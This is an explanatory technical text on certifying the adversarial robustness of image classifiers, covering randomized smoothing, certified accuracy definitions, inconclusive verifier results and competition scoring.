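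### What to ask for with a verifier's results

An assessor first needs to establish that the verified network is the deployed one. A verdict for one network does not carry over to a retrained version, even if accuracy stays the same. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but α,β-CROWN could certify an average of 54% of 100 test images at a radius of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the networks.

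An assessor should ask for:

- the exact network file that the verifier received, with confirmation that the deployed system uses the same weights, number format and image processing;
- the verifier's version and settings, and whether its calculations round outward;
- the hardware and software on which the network will run, with an estimate of how far its scores differ from those of a high-precision calculation;
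- the verifier's results on benchmarks with known answers;
- a checkable proof or, failing that, the verdicts of an independently written verifier on a sample of the images.

The developer can also allow for rounding errors by requiring the verifier to prove a slightly larger margin. A verifier normally stops once it has proved that the margin stays above zero. If it instead has to prove that the margin stays above 0.001, for example, the certificate holds despite rounding errors of up to 0.0005 in each score.

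### How randomized smoothing produces a certificate

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f would give most often if fresh Gaussian noise were added to every value of x again and again. The noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every value.

A small change to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the winning label cannot lose many votes at once. Suppose that f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x. For an input at L2 distance d, the share is at least

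Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. This share is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to come from a sample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

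1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger, fresh batch and count the votes for the candidate. Using the first batch again would bias the count, because the candidate was chosen for doing well in it.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p from the count. The method of calculation ensures that the bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α.
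4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate label with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001 and the larger batch has 10,000 copies, of which 9,000 vote for "cat". The observed share is 0.9 and the lower bound is about 0.890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. For an altered image at distance 0.5, "cat" would still get at least 59% of all possible votes.

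If only 5,100 copies vote for "cat", the lower bound is about 0.495 and the procedure abstains, even though "cat" has a majority. It would return a certificate at about 5,155 votes. An abstention therefore does not show that g lacks robustness at that input.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all 10,000 agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 1.60. A small certified radius may reflect a small sample rather than a weak classifier.

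### What the error probability covers

The probability α applies to each certificate separately. A certificate can be false only if the lower bound is too high, which happens with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, a run over 1,000 test images should produce at most one false certificate on average, and an assessor cannot tell from the output which certificates are false.

For a whole population of inputs, the correction is a simple subtraction. Let r be the share of inputs at which g really is robust at the stated radius, and let c be the share that the procedure certifies on average. Every certified input is either robust or falsely certified. The robust ones make up at most r of the population. An input that is not robust receives a certificate with probability at most α, so the falsely certified ones make up at most α. Therefore

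c ≤ r + α, and so r ≥ c − α.

If the procedure certifies 62% of the population at α = 0.001, g is robust on at least 61.9% of it. The same bound holds when both shares include only correctly labelled inputs, so robust accuracy is at least certified accuracy minus α. A test set gives only an estimate of c, the certified share of the population, and with 1,000 images the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than 0.1 percentage points.

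An assessor who wants to state that every certificate in a list is true needs a smaller α. With 1,000 images and fresh noise for each, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%. Dividing α by the number of images solves this, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. At one in a million per image, the chance of any false certificate among the 1,000 is at most 0.1%. In the example with 9,000 votes, this would reduce the radius only from 0.61 to 0.60.

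The same rule applies when one certificate depends on several estimates. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level σ for each image and a second to classify it. Each step can fail, so the paper allows each an error probability of α/2, which keeps the total at most α. The method must also certify that σ stays the same throughout the region, because a different σ defines a different classifier g.

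Developers can unintentionally raise the error probability above the stated α by rerunning the procedure on images where it abstained and keeping any success. With three attempts, the error probability for an image can be as high as 3α.

### The deployed vote

A smoothing certificate applies to g, which takes the majority vote over all possible noisy copies of an input, but a deployed system can only sample a finite number of them. In the example above, "cat" might win 59% of all possible votes at distance 0.5. If the system draws 100 copies there and only one other label competes, "cat" will lose the vote about 3% of the time, even though the certificate is true. Drawing more copies, or abstaining when the vote is close, makes such errors rarer.

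This probably explains much of a result from Jin and colleagues, who tested smoothing certificates on MNIST digits with α at 0.001. They looked for altered images within the certified radius that changed the outcome. With very strong noise, they succeeded on 21% of the certified images when each vote used 100 copies, and on 5% when it used 10,000. But they tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and decided every one by a finite vote, so a single unlucky vote could count as a success. They also did not separate the effects of sampling and rounding, so the 21% is not a measured rate of false certificates.

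Rounding inside the network matters less for smoothing than for other verifiers, because the theorem holds for any classifier f, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate, and calculating the radius also involves rounding. If the hardware changes f's labels, the certificates have to be recalculated.

An assessor reviewing smoothing results should ask for σ, the sizes of both batches, the value of α for each certificate, and confirmation that α covers every estimate and every repeated attempt. They should also ask how many noisy copies the deployed system uses for each decision and what it does when the vote is close.

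## How certified accuracy is calculated and what it measures

For a test set of n inputs and a radius ε, the formula is

certified accuracy = (number of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves robust at ε) / n.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 test images, with an L∞ radius of 2/255, and suppose the results are as follows.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 60 |
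| Correct and verified | 620 |
| Correct and refuted | 170 |
| Correct and inconclusive | 150 |

Certified accuracy is 620/1,000, or 62.0%. The formula counts the 150 inconclusive images as uncertified, which is only one way of treating them. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, is 94.0%.

### Certified, robust, empirical and clean accuracy

For one network, one test set and one radius, four measures always come in the same order:

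certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first two inequalities hold because a sound verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound. The third holds because an attack can always leave the image unchanged, so any image the model already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack.

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over the whole distribution of inputs. Under that definition, the lower bound must also allow for sampling error.

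Certified accuracy should not be higher than accuracy under attack, so an assessor can easily check for errors by comparing the two. This check would have exposed the false certificates for the network that Tobler and colleagues rescaled.

The gap between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy is harder to interpret because it combines robust images that the verifier failed to certify with non-robust images for which the search found no counterexample. In practice, an assessor sees only the total because nobody knows the true robust accuracy. In the example, the verifier's own search refuted 170 images and left 770, so empirical robust accuracy is 77.0%, which is 15 points above certified accuracy. If the true robust accuracy were 68%, 6 of those points would be robust images that the verifier failed to certify, and 9 would be images with counterexamples that the search missed.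 If a stronger attack broke another 70 images, empirical robust accuracy would fall to 70.0% and the gap to 8 points, with no change to the network or its certificates.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, certified 50.09% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 on one network, while 68.76% survived an attack. On an earlier network trained with the same settings, CROWN had certified 51.35% and a complete verifier 63.24%, so CROWN's loose bounds probably account for about 12 of the 19 points between the first network's certified and attack results.

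### Similar percentages with different meanings

A verifier tests each image against a label. If it uses the recorded true label, a misclassified image fails immediately because the unaltered image is already a counterexample, so every "verified" result counts toward certified accuracy. If it uses the classifier's own answer, it can also verify wrong answers. Suppose it does so for 25 of the 60 misclassified images. The certified ratio, which is the share of all images verified whether or not they are classified correctly, is then 645/1,000, or 64.5%.

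Another measure is the share of correctly labelled images that are verified, which is 620/940, or 66.0%. A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 100% on both of these measures, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

Published definitions often don't clearly distinguish these three measures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* defines certified accuracy as the proportion of images for which a verifier proves robustness, which, taken literally, is the certified ratio. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* uses similar words, but its formula tests against the recorded label, so it counts only correctly classified images. In *LipNeXt*, a paper on large networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) refer to "the proportion of correctly predicted inputs that are also provably robust". That phrase describes the 66.0%, but they presumably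 mean a share of all test images, since they compare their results with earlier certified accuracies.

The choice of denominator can change which network looks better. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, an older network called AOL has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a certified accuracy of 64.0%, while a version of LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2%. As a share of the images each network classifies correctly, the certified images make up 89% for AOL and 86% for LipNeXt. AOL looks better by this measure, even though it certifies about nine fewer of every hundred test images.

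Certified accuracy equals the share of correctly classified images that are certified, multiplied by clean accuracy (66.0% × 94.0% = 62.0%). It is simpler for an assessor to ask for the counts and calculate any of these percentages from them.

### What the number depends on besides the network

Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

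Certified accuracy depends just as much on the choice of distance. For CIFAR-10, the corners of the L∞ region of radius 2/255 are at an L2 distance of 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.435, from its center. An L2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 0.435 to cover the whole L∞ region. Conversely, an L∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008. Certified accuracies for different distances are not comparable without this conversion, which usually weakens the guarantee considerably.

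Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, as the 12-point difference between CROWN and a complete verifier shows, and on the verifier's time limit. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds did not change its comparison of CIFAR-10 networks and cut the total verification time for one training method from 1,311 hours to 208. But those networks had been trained to be easy to verify, and a shorter limit could lower an ordinary network's certified accuracy much more.

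The percentage also depends on which test images are counted. A benchmark for comparing verifiers may leave out misclassified images and images on which an attack succeeds, because they don't challenge a verifier. In the example, that would remove 230 images, and the verifier would prove 620 of the remaining 770, or 80.5%, which is a fair score for the verifier but not the network's certified accuracy.

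Certified accuracy also depends on the number of classes. Hu and colleagues trained and tested one network design on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on 400 of those classes chosen at random. At an L2 radius of 1, its certified accuracy was 21.1% on all 1,000 classes and 30.0% on the 400.

The size of the test set also limits how precise certified accuracy can be. With 100 images, changing the result for one image changes certified accuracy by one percentage point. Estimating certified accuracy on new images adds a larger uncertainty.

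### Curves over many radii

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-based methods calculate a certified radius for each image, so one pass over the test set gives certified accuracy at every radius r. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least r. Its curve starts at or near clean accuracy and never rises as r increases. A verifier that checks only a given radius has to be run again for each point on the curve.

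Curves for different networks can cross, so a developer who reports a single radius could make either one look better. Without extra training data, the larger LipNeXt network in Hu and colleagues' comparison has higher certified accuracy than AOL at 36/255 (73.2% against 64.0%) but lower at 108/255 (43.3% against 49.0%).

Points on a published curve may also come from different networks. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for a radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and another for a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The certified accuracies reported at the two radii therefore don't describe a single network that someone could deploy.

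### Average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius with one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images and abstentions as zero. It equals the area under the curve.

The denominator varies here too. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the measure as the average over correctly classified images only. If 940 of 1,000 images are correct and their average radius is 0.50, that version gives 0.50, while the usual version, which divides by all 1,000 images, gives 0.47.

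Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius. They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius if the procedure draws enough noisy copies of each input, because every copy gets that answer.

In the example, two classes are equally common, the noise level σ is 1 and the error probability is 0.001. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

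| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, same label always | Average radius, 90% of votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the sample grows, the ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead. A reader could see that it is useless from the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because its certified accuracy is at most 50% at every radius.

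This happens because the radius rises steeply when the vote is nearly unanimous. With σ at 1 and 100,000 copies, raising the correct share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius. Raising another image's correct share from zero to 76% adds the same amount, but only this second change corrects a wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues also found the effect in practice on CIFAR-10, where training methods with a higher average radius did worse on hard images than simple training on noisy images. They then modified the simple method to concentrate on easy images, partly by discarding hard ones during training, and set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10. They also reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the underlying classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven based the claim on average radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at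 every radius.

One recommendation is to report how the share of votes for the correct class is distributed across the test images. For a known noise level σ, this contains the same information as the full curve of certified accuracy against radius. An assessor who receives only an average radius cannot work out how many images are certified at the radius that matters.

### How tuning inflates the figures

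Certified training methods train a network so that a verifier can prove more about it, which usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. Each method has settings that control the tradeoff between certified and clean accuracy, and most papers publish results for only one choice of settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* argues that comparisons of these results can reflect how much each method was tuned rather than how good it is.

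For each method and benchmark, the study ran an automatic search of 300 trials. It kept the settings for which no alternative improved certified or clean accuracy without lowering the other. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search found settings for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, that gave a certified accuracy of 60.94% and a clean accuracy of 76.33%. The best earlier result had a certified accuracy of 57.11% and a clean accuracy of 67.60%.

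At 8/255, much of the apparent progress disappeared. Plain interval training, the oldest method tested, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, compared with 35.27% for MTL-IBP, a method from 2024. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was about three percentage points higher.

A more basic fault is that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results, so the test images are no longer new to the procedure that produced the network. The study repeated its CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set, made up of 20% of the training images. At 2/255, tuning on the test set gave better results for every method, and at 8/255 it nearly always did. The study concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the difference may arise because setting images aside for validation can leave fewer for training.

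The study's main results still use settings tuned on the test set, for comparability. An assessor should ask whether the developer also tuned settings on the test set. If so, the proofs are still valid for those images, but the reported percentage probably overstates certified accuracy on other images. A fair estimate requires test images that were not used for tuning.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

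The table gives leading results from 2026 for certificates that involve no sampling.

| Dataset | Distance and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% | *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
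| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The L2 results for CIFAR-10 come from a network trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues train in the 16-bit BFloat16 format, and Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant, and therefore every certificate, then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

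Interval-based training has stayed at about 35% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at that radius.

Randomized smoothing does much better on ImageNet at larger radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists an older smoothing method with certified accuracies of 45.0% at radius 1, about twice the 22.4% in the table, and 28.0% at radius 2. It ranks methods that use diffusion models higher still. Smoothing certificates do, however, have a small sampling error.

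### A proposed ceiling of 67.49%

Zhang and Sun argue that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Some images have no certain label, so even the best possible classifier makes errors. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. As evidence that such images are common, they cite a relabelling project in which people did not settle on a single label for more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images it covered.

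A robust classifier must assign each image's label to the whole region around it. Zhang and Sun represent this by blurring the distribution, replacing each image with a random point from its region. They prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error and usually increases it, because the classes overlap more. They then count as failures the blurred images within the radius of a class boundary and the label errors among the rest. For CIFAR-10, these total about 32.5%, which leaves 67.49% without either failure.

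The number depends on an estimate of how CIFAR-10 images are distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds the clouds together. With 3,072 values per image, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the clouds are. Regions of radius 2/255 around training images with different labels do not overlap, since Yang and colleagues found that the closest such images are 0.212 apart, more than 13 times the distance at which the regions would touch.

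The formula can also give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose each input is a single number, every input of class A is 0, every input of class B is 2.2, and the radius is 1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1.1 is correct and robust on all inputs, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Blurring spreads class A evenly from −1 to 1 and class B from 1.2 to 3.2. The formula then counts 40% of the blurred inputs as too close to the other class and gives a ceiling of 60%. This ceiling is too low because the formula requires robustness around points that blurring has already moved by up to the full radius.

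The certified results so far are consistent with the 67.49% ceiling. The best that Zhang and Sun knew of was 62.84%, and the 2026 result is 64.54%. L2 certificates can also test the ceiling, because an L2 radius of 0.435 covers every L∞ change of 2/255. Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius. A smoothed classifier with a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% at a radius of 0.435 would refute the ceiling.

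Results under attack are stronger evidence against the ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255, which applies to robust accuracy whether or not it is certified. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained kept 73.71% accuracy under standard attacks at 8/255. If the ceiling is correct, those attacks missed counterexamples on at least 6% of the test images, even though they searched four times as far. That is possible but seems unlikely. An assessor should treat 67.49% as an estimate from one model of the data, and should not reject a higher certified accuracy because of it.

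## How to count inconclusive verifier results

In the running example, the verifier was inconclusive on 150 of the 1,000 test images. Certified accuracy counts these images as failures, so it is 62.0%. Leaving them out gives 72.9%, and counting them as robust gives 77.0%. The network and its proofs are the same in all three cases, so an assessor needs to know which rule produced a percentage and the assumption behind that rule.

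### Why a verifier reaches no verdict

The most familiar cause of inconclusive results is the time limit. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, verifiers had 20 seconds per problem on two small sentence classifiers and up to 480 seconds per problem on traffic-sign networks.

Verification queries can run out of memory more often than they run out of time. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues ran 107,495 queries on 12 networks for MNIST digits, of which 6,205 ran out of memory and 3,432 ran out of time. The team sometimes ran up to 16 queries at once, which left less memory for each.

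An incomplete verifier can finish without an answer because its bounds are too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten 8. A simplified verifier proved that eight of the nine other digits could not outscore the 8 within the radius. For the digit 2, its lower bound on the margin was −0.036, so it could not certify the image. The full version of the same verifier raised that bound to 0.179 and certified the image.

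A result may also be inconclusive for technical reasons, such as a numerical solver failing to converge or the verifier not supporting some operation in the network. In the tests of C-program verifiers by Manino and colleagues, more than half of the inconclusive results took close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third took only seconds, which suggests that the tools had simply rejected the program. Randomized smoothing abstains when the sampled vote is too close, which is its equivalent of an inconclusive result.

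An assessor should ask for the number of inconclusive results from each cause. More time may resolve a timeout, but it won't help with an unsupported operation or with an incomplete verifier that has already finished.

### Undecided images are not a random sample

Verifiers have the most difficulty when the smallest margin in the region is close to zero. If it is 0.5, a rough bound is enough for a proof. If it is 0.001, the bound has to be almost exact, which can take a huge number of splits. If it is −0.001, counterexamples exist, but they may fill such a small part of the region that the search misses them. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports this pattern from tests of the same images at many radii. Even with an hour per query, many queries timed out, particularly near the radius where the result changes from verified to refuted.

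The number of undecided images therefore depends on the radius. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It verified 99.8% of its problems when three pixels could change and 98.8% with four, but 87.8% over all sizes from three to six pixels. At very large radii, the share of undecided images can fall again because counterexamples become easy to find. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) tested whether altered images could make a digit-reading network produce too long an output. With 30 minutes per image, its verifier proved robustness at small radii and attacks succeeded at large ones, but many images stayed undecided at the radii in between.

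Training also affects how many queries remain undecided. For one small MNIST network, Bosman and colleagues found that undecided queries left the largest safe radius uncertain for 5% of the test images. After training against attacks, the figure was 31% or 35%, depending on the attack. Such training can make a network more robust without making its robustness easier to prove. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) instead trains units to stay on or off throughout the region. It reports that the verified share generally stayed high as the radius grew, but dropped sharply for networks trained in other ways.

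The choice of verifier can greatly affect how many results are inconclusive. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran three verifiers on the same MNIST network with a 600-second limit. Of 960 correctly classified images, α,β-CROWN decided 868, VeriNet 580 and Oval 430.

A timeout is also not a sign that the network lacks robustness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs problems in which robustness is guaranteed, and verifiers still time out on some of them. The timeout rate depends on measurable features of the problem, such as the share of units that can be on or off within the region.

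### Four counting rules

| Treatment of the 150 images | Result | Claim about the test set that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not robust | 620/1,000 = 62.0% | At least 62.0% of the images are correctly labelled and robust |
| Leave out | 620/850 = 72.9% | Of the images with a verdict, 72.9% are correctly labelled and robust |
| Count as robust | 770/1,000 = 77.0% | At most 77.0% of the images are correctly labelled and robust |
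| Report an interval | 62.0% to 77.0% | Robust accuracy lies in this range |

The 60 misclassified images count as having a verdict.

The interval follows from simple counting. Let V be the number of verified images, U the number of inconclusive ones and n the size of the test set. Some unknown number k of the inconclusive images are in fact robust, so

robust accuracy = (V + k) / n.

Since k is between 0 and U, robust accuracy is between V/n and (V + U)/n. These bounds hold whatever caused the missing verdicts and however the undecided images differ from the others. Without further information, the interval cannot be narrowed, because k = 0 and k = 150 are both consistent with every verdict the verifier returned.

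The interval relies on the existing verdicts being right. A false proof can make the lower end too high, and a false counterexample can make the upper end too low. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers* found false counterexamples when it set the radius to 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest real counterexample. An assessor can catch most false counterexamples by running the network on each reported one and checking that it lies within the radius.

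This range would be just as wide with 10,000 images if 15% were still inconclusive, because it is not a confidence interval. It narrows only if the verifier reaches a verdict on a larger share of the images, and it does not include the additional uncertainty about new images.

Counting inconclusive images as robust gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so calling that 77.0% "verified" would be wrong. The limit also depends on how thoroughly the verifier searched for counterexamples. A tool that never searched for any would leave all 170 refuted images undecided, and the same rule would give 94.0%, the clean accuracy.

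### What leaving images out assumes

The 72.9% equals the robust accuracy of the whole test set only if the same share of the 150 undecided images, about 109, are robust. That assumption is odd because the 850 decided images include 60 misclassified ones, while every undecided image is correctly classified. Among the 790 correctly classified images with a verdict, 620 (78.5%) are robust. Applying that share to the undecided images would give a robust accuracy of 73.8%. This estimate is more consistent, but it still assumes that images the verifier could not decide are as likely to be robust as the correctly classified ones it could.

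The competition results allow a direct test of that assumption. On some sets of problems, α,β-CROWN decided every one, so we have verdicts for the problems that other tools left undecided. The table shows two cases, one with malware classifiers and one with the sentence classifiers.

| Problem set | Tool | Verified | Refuted | Inconclusive | Share verified, inconclusive left out | Interval | Share verified, all decided |
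|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | CORA | 116 | 10 | 24 | 92.1% | 77.3% to 93.3% | 80.7% |
| Sentences | Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 | 29.7% | 25.7% to 39.0% | 38.7% |

α,β-CROWN verified 121 of the malware problems and refuted 29. The property therefore held in only 5 of the 24 problems that CORA left undecided, and leaving them out makes the result 11 points too high. On the sentence problems the error goes the other way. α,β-CROWN verified 418 and refuted 662, so the property held in 140 of the 143 problems that Bright left undecided. CORA had mostly missed counterexamples and Bright had mostly missed proofs. Both intervals contain the correct share.

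Leaving out undecided images does little harm when there are few of them, because if a share u of the images is undecided, the result can be wrong by at most u. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, leaves timeouts out of its robustness statistics and reports how common they were. With a limit of 45 seconds per query, 1% of cases timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% on a network for taxiing aircraft, so the error is at most one point for the first two and five for the third. In the running example, the 72.9% could be up to 11 points too high or 4 points too low.

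### Comparing two networks

Counting inconclusive images as failures never overstates a network's robust accuracy, provided the proofs are valid. But it can rank two networks in the wrong order, because one may have a lower certified accuracy only because its robustness is harder to prove. Suppose network A is the network from the running example, and network B has the same clean accuracy but was trained against attacks.

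| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 60 | 60 |
| Correct and verified | 620 | 580 |
| Correct and refuted | 170 | 110 |
| Correct and inconclusive | 150 | 250 |
| Certified accuracy | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Interval for robust accuracy | 62.0% to 77.0% | 58.0% to 83.0% |
| Inconclusive images that later prove robust | 60 | 160 |
| Robust accuracy with all verdicts complete | 68.0% | 74.0% |

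A's four-point lead becomes a six-point lead for B once every image has a verdict. If only 60 of B's 250 undecided images had been robust, B would have finished at 64.0% and A would have kept its lead. The initial results are compatible with both outcomes. Using the two intervals alone, an assessor can call A more robust on these images only if the lower end of A's interval is above the upper end of B's.

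Ladner and colleagues report a real case. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at an L∞ radius of 2/255. One network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with timeouts on another 6.58% of the images. A wider version reached 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the results don't show which is more robust. If the same share of the timed-out images is robust in both networks, the wider one has the higher robust accuracy when that share exceeds about 74%. They report two more such pairs with overlapping intervals, one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and one for a set of small ImageNet photographs. Developers had trained all six networks for verification, so the problem isn't limited to networks that are unusually hard to verify.

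Maleki and Adibi show how much certified accuracy can depend on the verifier. They compared two MNIST networks of the same design at an L∞ radius of 0.1. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 42% of the images for the first network and 82% for the second, while a slower one based on semidefinite programming certified 88% for both. Attacks succeeded on 10% of the images for the first network and 12% for the second, so the first network's robust accuracy is between 88% and 90%, and the second's is exactly 88%. The first network is therefore at least as robust as the second, although the fast verifier's result for it was 40 points lower. The second network did better on the fast verifier because its training had used the same kind of bound. Developers often settle for the faster verifier because the slower one needs so much time, about five and a half hours per image in this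 comparison.

### Intervals for every radius

Bosman and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one fixed radius leaves out too much information. For each correctly classified image, they instead estimate the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the label stays correct. They call the spread of these radii across images a robustness distribution.

The MNIST search covered 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. A proof at one radius covers every smaller one, and a counterexample holds at every larger one. A search can therefore start in the middle and discard about half the remaining radii after each verdict. A timeout would stall this search, so for the first 12 networks the team ran two queries at once, at different radii, and used whichever finished first to narrow the range.

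If some radii stay undecided, the team uses the largest verified radius as a conservative estimate and records the smallest refuted radius as an upper limit. For example, if an image is verified at 0.003, undecided at 0.005 and 0.007, and refuted at 0.009, its largest safe radius is at least 0.003 and below 0.009.

These two numbers per image give an interval for robust accuracy at any radius r. The lower end is the share of images with a verified radius of at least r. The upper end is the share whose smallest refuted radius is above r. For a figure on the whole test set, misclassified images count as failures at both ends.

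The share of results affected by undecided queries varied greatly between networks. For the 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, undecided queries widened the range in only 61 of 2,301 cases. For convolutional MNIST networks trained against attacks, they did so for 73% to 100% of the test images, depending on the network and the training method. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks, 47% to 62% of the test images had no verdict at any radius the search tried. The team chose not to add images just because they were easy to verify, since this would have biased the sample. They also excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from most of the later analysis.

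*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar search that reuses information from the verifier's runs at earlier radii and returns both limits when time runs out. Even without such a search, an assessor can use results at other radii to resolve some inconclusive ones. If the verifier timed out on an image at 2/255 but certified it at 3/255, the image counts as verified at both radii.

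### Scoring in the verification competition

The 2026 competition gave a tool 10 points for each correct verdict, whether "verified" or "refuted", zero for an inconclusive result, and −150 for a wrong verdict. If a verdict is correct with probability p, its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. Below that threshold, a tool scores better on average by returning an inconclusive result.

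On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct results, more than Bright's 937. But the organisers counted another 86 of NeuralSAT's results as wrong, and the penalty left it with −3,270 points, while Bright scored 9,370.

Tools received no bonus for speed within the time limit. The person who proposed each set of problems also set its time limits, and all tools ran on machines of equal cost. The organisers measured each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjusted the time limits accordingly.

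These scores rank verifiers. A verifier scores zero for an inconclusive result, and that zero is not evidence for or against the network's robustness at that input.

### Running several verifiers in sequence

If several sound verifiers examine the same image, one proof is enough to certify it, even if all the others fail. Maleki and Adibi use this in what they call a cascade, where the verifier that needs the least computation runs first on every image and each more demanding one runs only on the images still unproven. The certified share is at least as high as that of the best single verifier in the cascade.

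Certified accuracy can also be higher when two verifiers are combined. In one of the paper's MNIST experiments, the faster verifier certified 14% of the images and the slower one 22%, but together they certified 36%, because the slower verifier had failed to converge on some images that the faster one could certify. Attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 48%, so adding the faster verifier narrowed the interval from 22%–48% to 36%–48%. It also cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

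One procedure labels an image "non-robust" if all the verifiers in a cascade fail to certify it. An assessor should record such an image as inconclusive unless a counterexample has been found.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) counts a wrong label as ruled out if at least one verifier proves that it can't win within the radius. One verifier may rule out "dog" and another may rule out "frog". The image is certified once every wrong label is ruled out, even if no verifier could have certified it alone.

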